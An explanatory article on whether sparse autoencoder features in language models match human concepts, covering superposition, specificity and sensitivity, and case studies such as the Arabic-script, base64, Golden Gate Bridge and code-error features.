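# Do features recovered from neural networks match human concepts? The evidence and its limits

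## What a feature is and what it means for one to match a concept

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that performs a long series of arithmetic operations. Its settings come from training on text, not from a programmer. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. The activation carries much of what the network has computed about the token so far, but nobody decided what each number would mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what activations mean.

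One of the main tools for interpreting neural networks is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. Researchers call these components features. Many of them look like things people already have names for, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or the Golden Gate Bridge, although nobody gave the SAE those names. The resemblance could reflect the network, the text it processes, or the people interpreting the features. Which it reflects depends partly on what "match" means.

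### Neurons and directions

A single position in the list is the obvious place to look for meaning. Researchers call a position a neuron in layers where the architecture handles each position separately. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to a single concept, such as curves in an image, but many are not. In the image-recognition network Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like these, which respond to more than one concept, are called polysemantic.

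If single neurons are the wrong unit, directions might be the right one. An activation of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space, usually one that involves many neurons. Projecting the activation onto the direction, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, measures how strongly the direction is present. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

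The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The hypothesis has known exceptions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which days and months lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, so no single direction can capture them.

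### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as slightly overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes little interference if the features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together.

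*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates superposition in a tiny network trained to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, gave each its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

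The drawback is interference between features. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so if two neighbours are both present at strength 1, projecting onto one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1 (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). The network has to work despite the excess or filter it out.

Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and polysemantic neurons are not enough to confirm it. Shi and colleagues show that if two features at right angles are both rotated by 45° relative to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though they are still at right angles and so not in superposition. Bricken and colleagues worked out another case, with a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together. The network's prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic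 neuron even without superposition. Barez and colleagues point out that methods like SAEs can also return interpretable features when there is no superposition, so finding such features is weak evidence for it.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE approximates each activation x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1. The number fᵢ(x) is the value the feature takes on this input (confusingly, the literature calls this an activation as well), and b is a constant offset. The full set of directions is the dictionary. An encoder computes the values:

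fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset cᵢ. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, and a feature is active on a token when its value is above zero.

Training adjusts all of this to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature values. Each dᵢ is fixed at length 1 because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to compensate. Later designs enforce sparsity differently, for instance by keeping only the k largest values, but they also trade accuracy against the number of active features.

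A two-number example shows what the penalty does. Shi and colleagues use three directions spaced 120° apart in a plane:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the offsets are zero, each wᵢ equals dᵢ, and λ = 0.1. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 2, then x = (−1, 1.73). Neither coordinate alone identifies the feature. The encoder's three projections are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the feature values are 0, 2 and 0. The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

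But the three directions add up to zero, so 1·d₁ + 3·d₂ + 1·d₃ gives the same point as 2·d₂. This description of the activation is just as accurate and has a penalty of 0.5. The penalty is the only reason to choose the version with one feature.

If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 2, then x = (1, 1.73) and the projections are 1, 1 and −2. The encoder finds the right two features but at half their true strength, so the squared error is 1 and the loss rises to 1.2. The scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together.

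Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues split activations of 512 numbers into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

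*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call "features", from single neurons to the nodes of a circuit. Two senses matter most and are easy to confuse. A feature is one unit of a trained SAE, while a true feature is a variable that the network itself uses. Shi and colleagues call the SAE's units "latents" to avoid this confusion, since the method is supposed to establish whether those units coincide with the network's own features.

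### Does interpretability come for free?

The SAE is trained on lists of numbers, with a penalty for using features. Its loss contains no concepts, and no labels mark a passage as Arabic or a line of code as buggy. The tutorial *An intuitive explanation of sparse autoencoders* states that "we aren't optimizing for interpretability". The argument is that if features still line up with human concepts, the alignment must reflect something that was already there, because nobody built it in.

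There is a precedent from the 1990s, when researchers applied the same kind of sparse decomposition to photographs of natural scenes. The resulting components resembled the response patterns of cells in the primary visual cortex, although the objective did not refer to those cells either.

Training produces only a numbered unit, which has to be named afterward. A person or a language model reads the passages on which the unit is most active, or the words it makes more likely in the output, and proposes a description. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are no ground-truth labels to check this description against. Leaving labels out of the loss therefore removes one source of bias, but the description can still reflect the habits of the person or model that wrote it.

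The sparsity penalty also encodes a guess about what concepts are like. An early interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, chose sparsity on the expectation that only a few features would be active at any one time. Bricken and colleagues appeal to a long-standing hypothesis that many natural variables in the world are sparse. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) says that researchers often use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability because training cannot optimise human ratings directly. Where the guess is wrong, an SAE may miss the concept. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues more generally that no SAE design is guaranteed to find every concept in a model.

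Human judgment also influences how an SAE's settings are chosen. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory. They relied instead on several signals, the first of which was manual inspection: "Do the features seem interpretable?" The others were how often features fired, reconstruction error, and tests on toy models with known answers. A feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) appeared so reliably that they also used its presence to check whether a training run had gone wrong.

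Picking among training runs by eye can raise the share of features that look sensible, which is a reason to distrust claims that most features are interpretable. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a well-tested individual feature. The choice affects a handful of settings rather than individual features, so it is hard to see how it could make one direction among thousands match Arabic script.

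Even with a perfectly blind procedure, a feature might match a human concept only because people wrote the training text and it is full of such concepts. Bricken and colleagues concede that an SAE could in theory pick up structure in the data that is irrelevant to what the network does.

### Four things "this is the X feature" can mean

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. A concept in this sense doesn't need a human name. Elhage and colleagues raise the possibility that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, relies on some chemical structure that nobody yet understands. People can also understand a unit without being able to name it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) counts a unit as interpretable if a person can tell which examples activate it, even if they can't put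 the pattern into words. Matching a human concept is therefore a stricter condition than being meaningful. The statement that a unit "is the X feature" can mean four different things, each of which could be true while the others are false.

The most modest claim is that the feature fires mainly on X. This is a claim about specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. (Statisticians call this precision and use "specificity" for something else.) If a feature is active on 50 tokens and 45 of them concern X, its specificity is 90%. Human raters, language models or an automatic test can check whether the inputs that activate the feature concern X. The sample should include weak activations as well as strong ones, since a feature can respond almost only to X when strongly active but to many other things when weakly active. Bricken and colleagues put the most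 effort into specificity because high specificity is the most direct evidence against polysemanticity.

A stronger reading is that the feature fires on most X. Sensitivity, or recall, measures how often the feature is active when the concept is present. In the example it is only 45%, despite the excellent specificity. The passages that activate the feature most strongly cannot reveal the cases it misses. To count those, one needs text already labelled for the concept. Barez and colleagues describe one cause of misses, called absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S does not fire on "short" because a more specialised feature for "short" fires instead.

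Both of these concern inputs. Someone might instead mean that the feature affects outputs as X should, so that raising it makes the network write about X and removing it has the opposite effect. Only intervention can test this, either by clamping, which holds the feature at a chosen value while the network runs, or by ablation, which sets it to zero. These tests are useful because the standard SAE is trained on activations and never on the network's output, so its training could not have directly arranged a fitting effect on the output. The results still need careful interpretation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance (changing a component changes behaviour) from causal role (what the component computes), and note that other parts of a network can partly compensate for an ablation, which makes its effect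 harder to measure.

The strongest claim is that the network itself uses the feature as a unit. A successful intervention does not establish this, because a direction that is not a feature can also affect the output. In the two-number example, the vector (0.5, 0.87) is not one of the three features but lies midway between d₁ and d₂. Pushing the activation along it raises the projection onto each of them by half the size of the push, so the output would change in a regular and perhaps sensible way.

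Hu and colleagues describe SAE features as underdetermined because the same activity can be decomposed in other ways. Researchers can repeat training runs to see whether the same features come back, use artificial data with known true features to test whether the method finds them, and run controls with random parts to see whether equally convincing features turn up where there is nothing to find. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took an agnostic position, but thought that finding similar features in separately trained models favoured the first view.

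## Features with a checkable definition: DNA, Arabic script and base64

To measure how well a feature matches a concept, researchers need a way to tell where the concept is present without looking at the feature. For most concepts, a person or a language model has to judge. A formula is enough for a few concepts, and Bricken and colleagues used these for their most detailed case studies in October 2023.

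Their network was a transformer, the standard design for language models, but with only one layer. They trained an SAE on the activations of the layer's 512 neurons and picked out four of the 4,096 features it learned. The four respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences (such as CCTGGTACTGTACG) and base64 strings (such as dQw4w9WgXcQ, the end of a YouTube link).

The team says it "cherry-picked" these features because they are easy to analyse. Another feature's concept, text about fantasy games, is their example of one that would be much harder to define. They present the case studies as an existence proof, meaning evidence that an SAE can find at least some units that closely match a human concept. One good case is enough for that, so choosing easy features doesn't weaken the claim. But the four features are only 0.1% of the dictionary and may not be typical of the rest. To learn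 about the others, the team had a blinded rater score a random sample.

Properties that a formula can recognise from the characters alone are surface properties of the text, which strengthens the worry that an SAE may pick up structure the network doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues addressed this worry separately, using a network whose weights they had shuffled and tests of each feature's effect on the output.

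### Scoring a string

The formula compares two probabilities for a string of text s:

score(s) = log [ P(s | context) / P(s) ]

P(s | context) is the probability of the string in a given context, such as DNA. P(s) is its probability across all the training data, which the authors estimated by multiplying the overall frequencies of its tokens. A score above zero means the string is more likely in that context than in general text. They used the logarithm because a feature adds linearly to the logits, which determine the next token's probability, so they expected features to track log-likelihoods.

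For DNA, they treated a sequence as random letters from A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. Suppose the tokens TGG and AGT each make up one in 100,000 training tokens. The string TGGAGT then has probability (1/4)⁶, or about 0.00024, as DNA and 10⁻¹⁰ as general text. The ratio is about 2.4 million, and its natural logarithm is 14.7. For base64, each of the 64 permitted characters has probability 1/64, and any other character has probability 10⁻¹⁰.

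Arabic and Hebrew need a different calculation, since their letters don't occur at random. Here the authors relied on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character and keeps each script in its own blocks of numbers. Bayes' rule simplifies the ratio:

P(s | Arabic) / P(s) = P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)

P(Arabic | s) is set to 1 if every character in the string s belongs to an Arabic block, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. If P(Arabic) is about 0.0013, an all-Arabic string scores 6.6 and any other string scores −16.4, so the formula is close to a yes-or-no test. A feature's value on a token can depend on the text before it, so each token gets the highest score among the strings that end at that token.

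None of these formulas refers to the network or the SAE, so a feature can fail the test.

### The Arabic feature

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active, about 620 times the base rate. The share is higher when the feature is more active. It is 25% among the weakest activations, still about 190 times the base rate, and 98% where the feature's value is above 5.

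The weak activations need an explanation. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a thesis that reprints the study, lists three possibilities:

- The formula is wrong. Spaces, punctuation and line breaks within Arabic text lie outside the Arabic blocks, so they count as non-Arabic.
- The network is unsure. If a feature's value reflects confidence, weak activations ought to be wrong some of the time, particularly in such a weak model.
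- The SAE is imperfect. If its dictionary is too small, true features that it has no room for may show up as weak activity spread across many other features.

Only the last of these counts against the SAE, and the study doesn't establish how much each contributes. The study argues that weak activations are less of a concern because, in a one-layer network, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its value, and most of this feature's total activity, weighted by value, comes from Arabic text. It describes this argument as only heuristic for deeper networks.

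The feature's sensitivity is less impressive. In a random sample of text, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, also often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second.

Bricken and colleagues summarised specificity and sensitivity together by correlating the feature's value with the formula's output over 40 million tokens, which gave a correlation of 0.74. For a rare concept, the correlation between two on-off signals is roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so a detector with no false positives that catches half of the cases would reach about 0.71. The feature's values are graded, so 0.74 doesn't convert exactly, but an on-off feature with a specificity of 81% would need a sensitivity of about 68% to reach that correlation.

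"Arabic" here refers to a script. The feature also responds to Farsi and Urdu, which a formula based on Unicode blocks couldn't distinguish from Arabic. More recent work suggests that features associated with a language often depend on how it is written. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding by Verma and colleagues that writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of features. Romanised text is rare in training data, however, which may explain some of the difference.

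### Gaps that other features fill

Another feature specific to Arabic script was active in exactly the five places where the main feature failed on "al-". A third feature fires on the first token of a split character, where the main one does not. The concept therefore seems to be spread over a few features, and the main one covers only part of it.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a similar case, a feature that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other features cover apostrophes in particular contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't".

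One cause may be the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network has a true feature for Arabic script and another for "al-", at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the SAE's "al-" feature instead points halfway between the two, it can represent the same point alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as good, so training favours an SAE in which the general Arabic feature switches off whenever the "al-" feature switches on.

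This is absorption, the same effect that makes a feature for words starting with S miss "short". *A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduced it with artificial data in which one true feature occurred only when another was also present. The SAE's unit for the general feature learned the right direction but did not fire when the narrower feature was present. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the loss. *SAEBench* (2025) points out that in real models, the cases a feature misses can look arbitrary.

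Absorption could explain the missing "al-", although the 2023 study predates the idea and didn't test for it. A simpler explanation for the split characters is that the separate features reflect different prediction tasks. After the first half of a character, the network has to predict the second half, while after a complete character almost anything in the script could follow.

In either case, one feature's sensitivity is a poor guide to how well the whole dictionary captures a concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) draws this conclusion from later work on a larger model and compares the pattern with the Arabic family. It also notes that such formulas don't extend to more sophisticated concepts.

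### When the feature and the formula disagree

The other three features have correlations with their formulas ranging from 0.38 to 0.80. These correlations don't measure the quality of the features alone, because a low value can result from a problem with either the feature or the formula.

| Concept | Correlation | Where the formula goes wrong | Where the feature goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | Excludes sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases | May miss the first few tokens of a sequence |
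| Arabic script | 0.74 | Excludes shared characters such as spaces and punctuation | Misses "al-" and the first part of split characters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Excludes shared characters such as spaces and punctuation | Fires weakly on some other scripts; may miss the first part of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | Includes other unusual strings, such as hexadecimal | Misses single digits |

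DNA is the clearest case of a feature that identifies its concept better than the formula does. DNA is often written in three-letter groups, but the space in TGG AGT makes the formula fail. If a space has the same tiny probability as a foreign character in base64, the score in the earlier example drops from 14.7 to −8.3. Bricken and colleagues looked at random examples from several levels of feature activity. In all but two of the cases where the feature and the formula disagreed, the feature correctly indicated DNA.

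In one of the examples, the string 5'-TCT, the feature fires on the punctuation before the letters. That punctuation isn't DNA, but DNA should come next, and switching the feature off made the network worse at predicting it. Strictly, the feature tracks something closer to "DNA is here or about to follow". The formula also has trouble with short tokens, since CAT could be part of a DNA sequence or the word for an animal, so the paper applied it only to groups of at least two tokens.

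The Hebrew feature has both false positives and misses. Some of its strong activations fall on spaces and punctuation that the formula doesn't count as Hebrew. It also fires weakly on other languages with non-Latin scripts, which is a real lapse in specificity. Some of its misses may occur because another feature fires on the token that begins most Hebrew characters and predicts the tokens that complete them.

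The base64 figure is the hardest to interpret. If both signals were either on or off, and every token that activated the feature also passed the formula, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that the feature covered only about 14% of the tokens that passed. Bricken and colleagues mostly attribute the low correlation to the formula being too broad. The formula compares base64 only with average text, so hexadecimal strings (numbers written with the digits 0–9 and the letters A–F) also score highly, because they use only characters allowed in base64 and look nothing like ordinary prose. The dictionary has a separate feature for hexadecimal. But the base64 feature also fails to fire on single digits within base64 strings, so the formula's breadth doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

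Explaining away disagreements like this carries some risk. The formula is valuable because it is independent of the feature, and it loses that independence if people assume it is wrong wherever the two conflict. The correction is safe for DNA, since anyone can see that TGG AGT is a sequence of bases without knowing what the feature does. The explanation for base64 is plausible, but a formula that excluded hexadecimal would test it better.

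### One base64 feature becomes three

The digits that the base64 feature misses led to the most surprising case study. A smaller dictionary of 512 features, trained on the same network, has only one base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 has three, which together seem to fire on the same tokens, and a dictionary of 16,384 has many more. When several narrower features replace a broad one in this way, it is called feature splitting.

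Two of the three base64 features were easy to tell apart. One activates more on letters and the other on digits. They make largely the same next tokens more likely, but the digit feature raises the probability of another digit much less. This is because the tokenizer would merge two neighbouring digits into one token, so 8 followed by 9 appears as 89. If the current token is a single digit, the next one can't start with a digit, even when the string is completely random. Distinguishing letters from digits therefore helps the network predict the next token, even though the distinction looks pointless to a person reading base64.

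The third feature had no obvious rule. One token that activated it particularly strongly was ICAgICAg, which is six spaces encoded in base64. This suggested that the feature might respond to base64 strings that encode readable text, rather than images or other data. To check, the team decoded the passages that most strongly activated each of the three features. Base64 turns every three bytes of data into four characters, and a passage can start partway through a group of four, so they looked for the stretch of each passage that decoded to the most printable characters. The top examples for the third feature contained readable text, but none of those for the other two did.

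Detecting this difference could help the network make better predictions. If the first byte in a group of three is a printable ASCII character, the first of the four base64 characters can take only 24 of its 64 possible values. Encoded text is therefore more predictable than encoded random data, although the study doesn't show which regularities the network uses.

The researchers' expectations can't easily explain this match, because they started with no category for "base64 that encodes text" and a person reading the strings can't see the distinction. They found the rule by looking at the feature's examples, so they could have seen a pattern that wasn't there. But decoding the strings provided a check that didn't depend on their impressions, and the other two features served as a comparison. The test covers only the strongest activations, so it provides less evidence about the feature's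 specificity than the Arabic figures do.

Splitting also complicates the idea of "the base64 feature", because the researchers found one such feature or three in the same network, depending on how many units they allowed. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, clustered into similar groups, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of it. In one of their larger dictionaries, they also found over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, and they acknowledge that the sparsity penalty may cause some of this splitting.

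Narrower features tend to miss more, at least judging by their examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this without formulas. The researchers gave a language model passages that activate a feature, asked it to write similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. They examined 1,347 features from a dictionary of about a million for the model Gemma 2 2B, choosing features whose activity a language model could predict well from a short description. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages.

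Poor imitations don't seem to be the cause. In a blinded check, people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven SAE designs. The 6% may not apply to the whole dictionary, because the method excluded most features in dictionaries of this size. These features were either too rare or stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text.

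### Is there a neuron that does the same job?

An SAE would be less interesting if it had only found a few neurons that already responded to a single concept. This is plausible, because an earlier Anthropic model, whose architecture was meant to make neurons more monosemantic, had a base64 neuron.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a neuron equivalent to the Arabic feature. They searched the 20 strongest examples for each neuron and found only one neuron with any Arabic among them: one example in Arabic, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. They also found that the feature's direction has 27 entries with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. A direction that coincided with a neuron would have one large entry and zeros elsewhere.

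Many small contributions could still cancel out, leaving one neuron to account for most of the feature's activity. Another test was therefore to find the neuron whose activity best tracked the feature's over about 40 million examples. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part, and many of the tokens it most promotes are Russian or Korean.

The same neuron is the closest match for the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of only 0.1. The best neuron for base64 has a correlation of 0.18 and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. DNA makes up a tiny part of what activates the neuron closest to the DNA feature. The closest features in a separately trained network have correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 with these four features.

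Most features appear to be like these. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appeared alongside the study, trained an SAE on another one-layer model. Of its features, 4% could each be explained well by a single neuron, another 4% by two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread across many neurons.

Neurons can still help explain a network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour, in this case subject-verb agreement (such as choosing "are" after "The parents"). They kept a chosen set of units, replaced all the others with their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

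About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result, similar to the number of SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the layer's output, whose individual dimensions have no special status, instead of the neurons. The rest of the gap came from a less accurate method of ranking units.

Arora and colleagues counted how many units it takes to reproduce a behaviour, while Bricken and colleagues asked whether any single unit stands for a concept. So a neuron that responds to several languages could belong to a small circuit and still be a poor detector of Arabic.

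## Named features in large models: a bridge, people and errors in code

No formula like the one for DNA can pick out every reference to the Golden Gate Bridge, let alone every mistake in a computer program. Templeton and colleagues ran into this problem in May 2024, when they moved from a one-layer network to Claude 3 Sonnet. (They reissued the study as a preprint in May 2026, but its results are about a model from early 2024.)

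The researchers trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They relied on a language model's ratings and on test inputs they wrote themselves instead of formulas.

### Rating the bridge feature

For the ratings, the team chose four features with simple descriptions: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, roughly 1,000 activations of each feature and asked it to score how well the description fitted the text:

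- 3: the description cleanly identifies the text that activates the feature
- 2: it is loosely related to that text, or related to the context nearby
- 1: it is related to the wider context but not near that text, or only vaguely related
- 0: it is irrelevant to the whole context

They also checked a number of the scores by hand.

All four features scored highly where they were strongly active. The bridge feature's strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge, but its weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The transit feature responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Its weak activations include assembly instructions about which holes to put a part through.

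Some of the possible reasons, such as an uncertain network or an imperfect SAE, also apply to the Arabic feature. Templeton and colleagues add that a feature might respond strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ideas, or that similar directions might interfere with each other. Interference is plausible because, in their map of the dictionary, the directions closest to the bridge feature's include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. The directions for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and the one for the Isle of Skye is further still.

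Suppose the Alcatraz direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the bridge direction. If Alcatraz is present at strength 10, its projection onto the bridge direction is 3, even if the text never mentions the bridge. Unless the encoder cancels this out, the bridge feature will be weakly active. On this account, a weak activation would often mean that something similar to the bridge is strongly present, which would explain why so many weak activations fall on landmarks.

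The ratings don't show how common such well-behaved features are, because the team picked these four for being easy to rate.

### Other languages and photographs

The feature could score highly on English text just by responding to a string of characters. To check, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several other languages and removed any English in parentheses. In all their examples, which include Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. The Chinese sentence translates the bridge's name, the Greek one spells out how the English sounds, and the two versions of the name have no characters in common.

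The feature also fires on photographs of the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, but the SAE's training data contained only text. Some features were strongly active on almost any image, so the team discarded those that also fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift. Of the rest, the bridge feature was the most active on a picture of the bridge. The next two most active features respond to places in San Francisco and to the city's phone numbers.

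These results are some of the best evidence that the match comes from the network rather than the SAE. An SAE's encoder does little more than multiply and add. If it was trained without photographs, it can't learn that a photograph and a Greek sentence are about the same bridge. The network must already give the two inputs a common component, which the SAE then detects.

Other features are also highly active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". Some respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, and others to phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges or famous landmarks. Because other features already track the individual words, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is less likely to be merely tracking one of them.

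None of this measures sensitivity. The opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is a very easy case, and the team chose the images by hand. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring sensitivity at scale because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. They add that a feature may represent something narrower than its label, in which case it won't respond reliably to text chosen to fit the label.

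Later work shows that the gap can be large. Tian and colleagues tested features in Gemma 2 2B and found eight that had automated interpretability scores above 0.9 but fired on none of the new passages written to resemble their examples. Three of the eight may have failed to fire because the passages began with the text that was supposed to activate the feature.

### Is a feature its strongest examples?

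*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a researcher whose team had trained similar SAEs, uses the weak activations to object to the way researchers name features. It argues that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security. The critic estimated by eye from the published graph that the name fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. By the study's own rubric, the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes only what water does in extreme cases.

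The usual ways of displaying a feature make this easy to miss. Templeton and colleagues show the 20 strongest examples, along with random samples from bands spaced evenly between zero and the feature's maximum activation. Suppose there are ten bands and 90% of a feature's activations are below a tenth of its maximum. The lowest band then covers that 90%, and the other nine cover the remaining 10%. The critic suggested labelling each band with the share of activations it contains.

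Templeton and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They didn't expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful, and wrote that rounding them down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. Their main argument was that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour.

Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with a value of 10 on 100 tokens about the bridge and a value of 1 on 900 tokens about other things. The label fits only 10% of the activations, but the bridge tokens account for 1,000 of the 1,900 units of total activity, or 53%. Their share of the feature's effect on reconstruction is even larger, because errors are squared. If the reconstruction is otherwise accurate, setting a value of 10 to zero adds 100 to the squared error, while setting a value of 1 to zero adds only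 1. Removing the feature from all 1,000 tokens would therefore add 10,900, of which the bridge tokens account for 10,000, or 92%.

10% specificity would also be remarkable for such a rare concept. If the bridge came up in one token in a million, it would be 100,000 times as common among the feature's activations as in general text. The feature is clearly strongly related to the bridge, but the objection is that the label leaves out most of what activates it.

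The claim about impact is harder to assess, because the argument that supported it for the Arabic feature applies only loosely to a deep model like Claude. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues set each active feature to zero in turn and measured the effect on the model's answer. The correlation between a feature's activity and the size of its effect was only 0.12. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects on the answer but was only the 70th most active. So high activity does not reliably indicate that a feature matters. These results compare different features, however, so a single feature's strong activations could still matter more than its weak ones.

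That narrower claim has some support. One of the critic's co-authors replied to the post, saying that removing small activations harms the model's next-token predictions, though less than removing large ones does. The co-author proposed weighting each activation by its value when measuring how well a label fits, as in the 53% figure above. Clamping can't settle the matter, because the experiment in which Claude identified itself as the bridge held the feature at ten times its natural maximum.

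How much the weak activations matter also depends on how the feature is used. Someone who wants to know what a feature mostly contributes to a reconstruction can reasonably ignore them. The critic's counterexample is an alarm that shuts down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature fires. If most activations have nothing to do with code errors, most alarms will be false. A higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms but would also miss errors that activate the feature only weakly.

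The same drift appears in other models. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as common and gives examples from a model that sorts news stories by topic. One feature's strongest activations are on text about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict more broadly. Another feature's strongest examples are about the Space Shuttle, but only some of its weaker ones involve spacecraft. A more accurate label might describe a feature at several levels of activity, for instance "the Golden Gate Bridge when strong, landmarks and other things when weak".

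### Narrowing down the code-error feature

For a feature from the smallest dictionary, the team instead guessed what it responded to, then wrote inputs that could prove the guess wrong.

The first example was a short Python function meant to add two numbers, "left" and "right", but with the second name misspelt as "rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling onward. On its own, this is weak evidence, because many features are active on any token and this one might have been responding to something else in the example.

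The feature also fired when the team put the same mistake into programs in C and Scheme, which look very different from Python and from each other, so it was not specific to Python.

Another possible explanation was that the feature detected spelling mistakes of any kind. The researchers tested this with a request in ordinary English that included directions to "turn rihgt", and the feature did not activate.

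The feature also fired when code divided 1 by 0, and when a function that repeats a message received −1 as the number of repetitions. Neither example contains a misspelling, so the feature does not detect only spelling mistakes in code. In the training text, the team found it active on other errors, including writing past the end of an array, adding text to a number and asserting that 1 equals 2. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though not necessarily all of them. They suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

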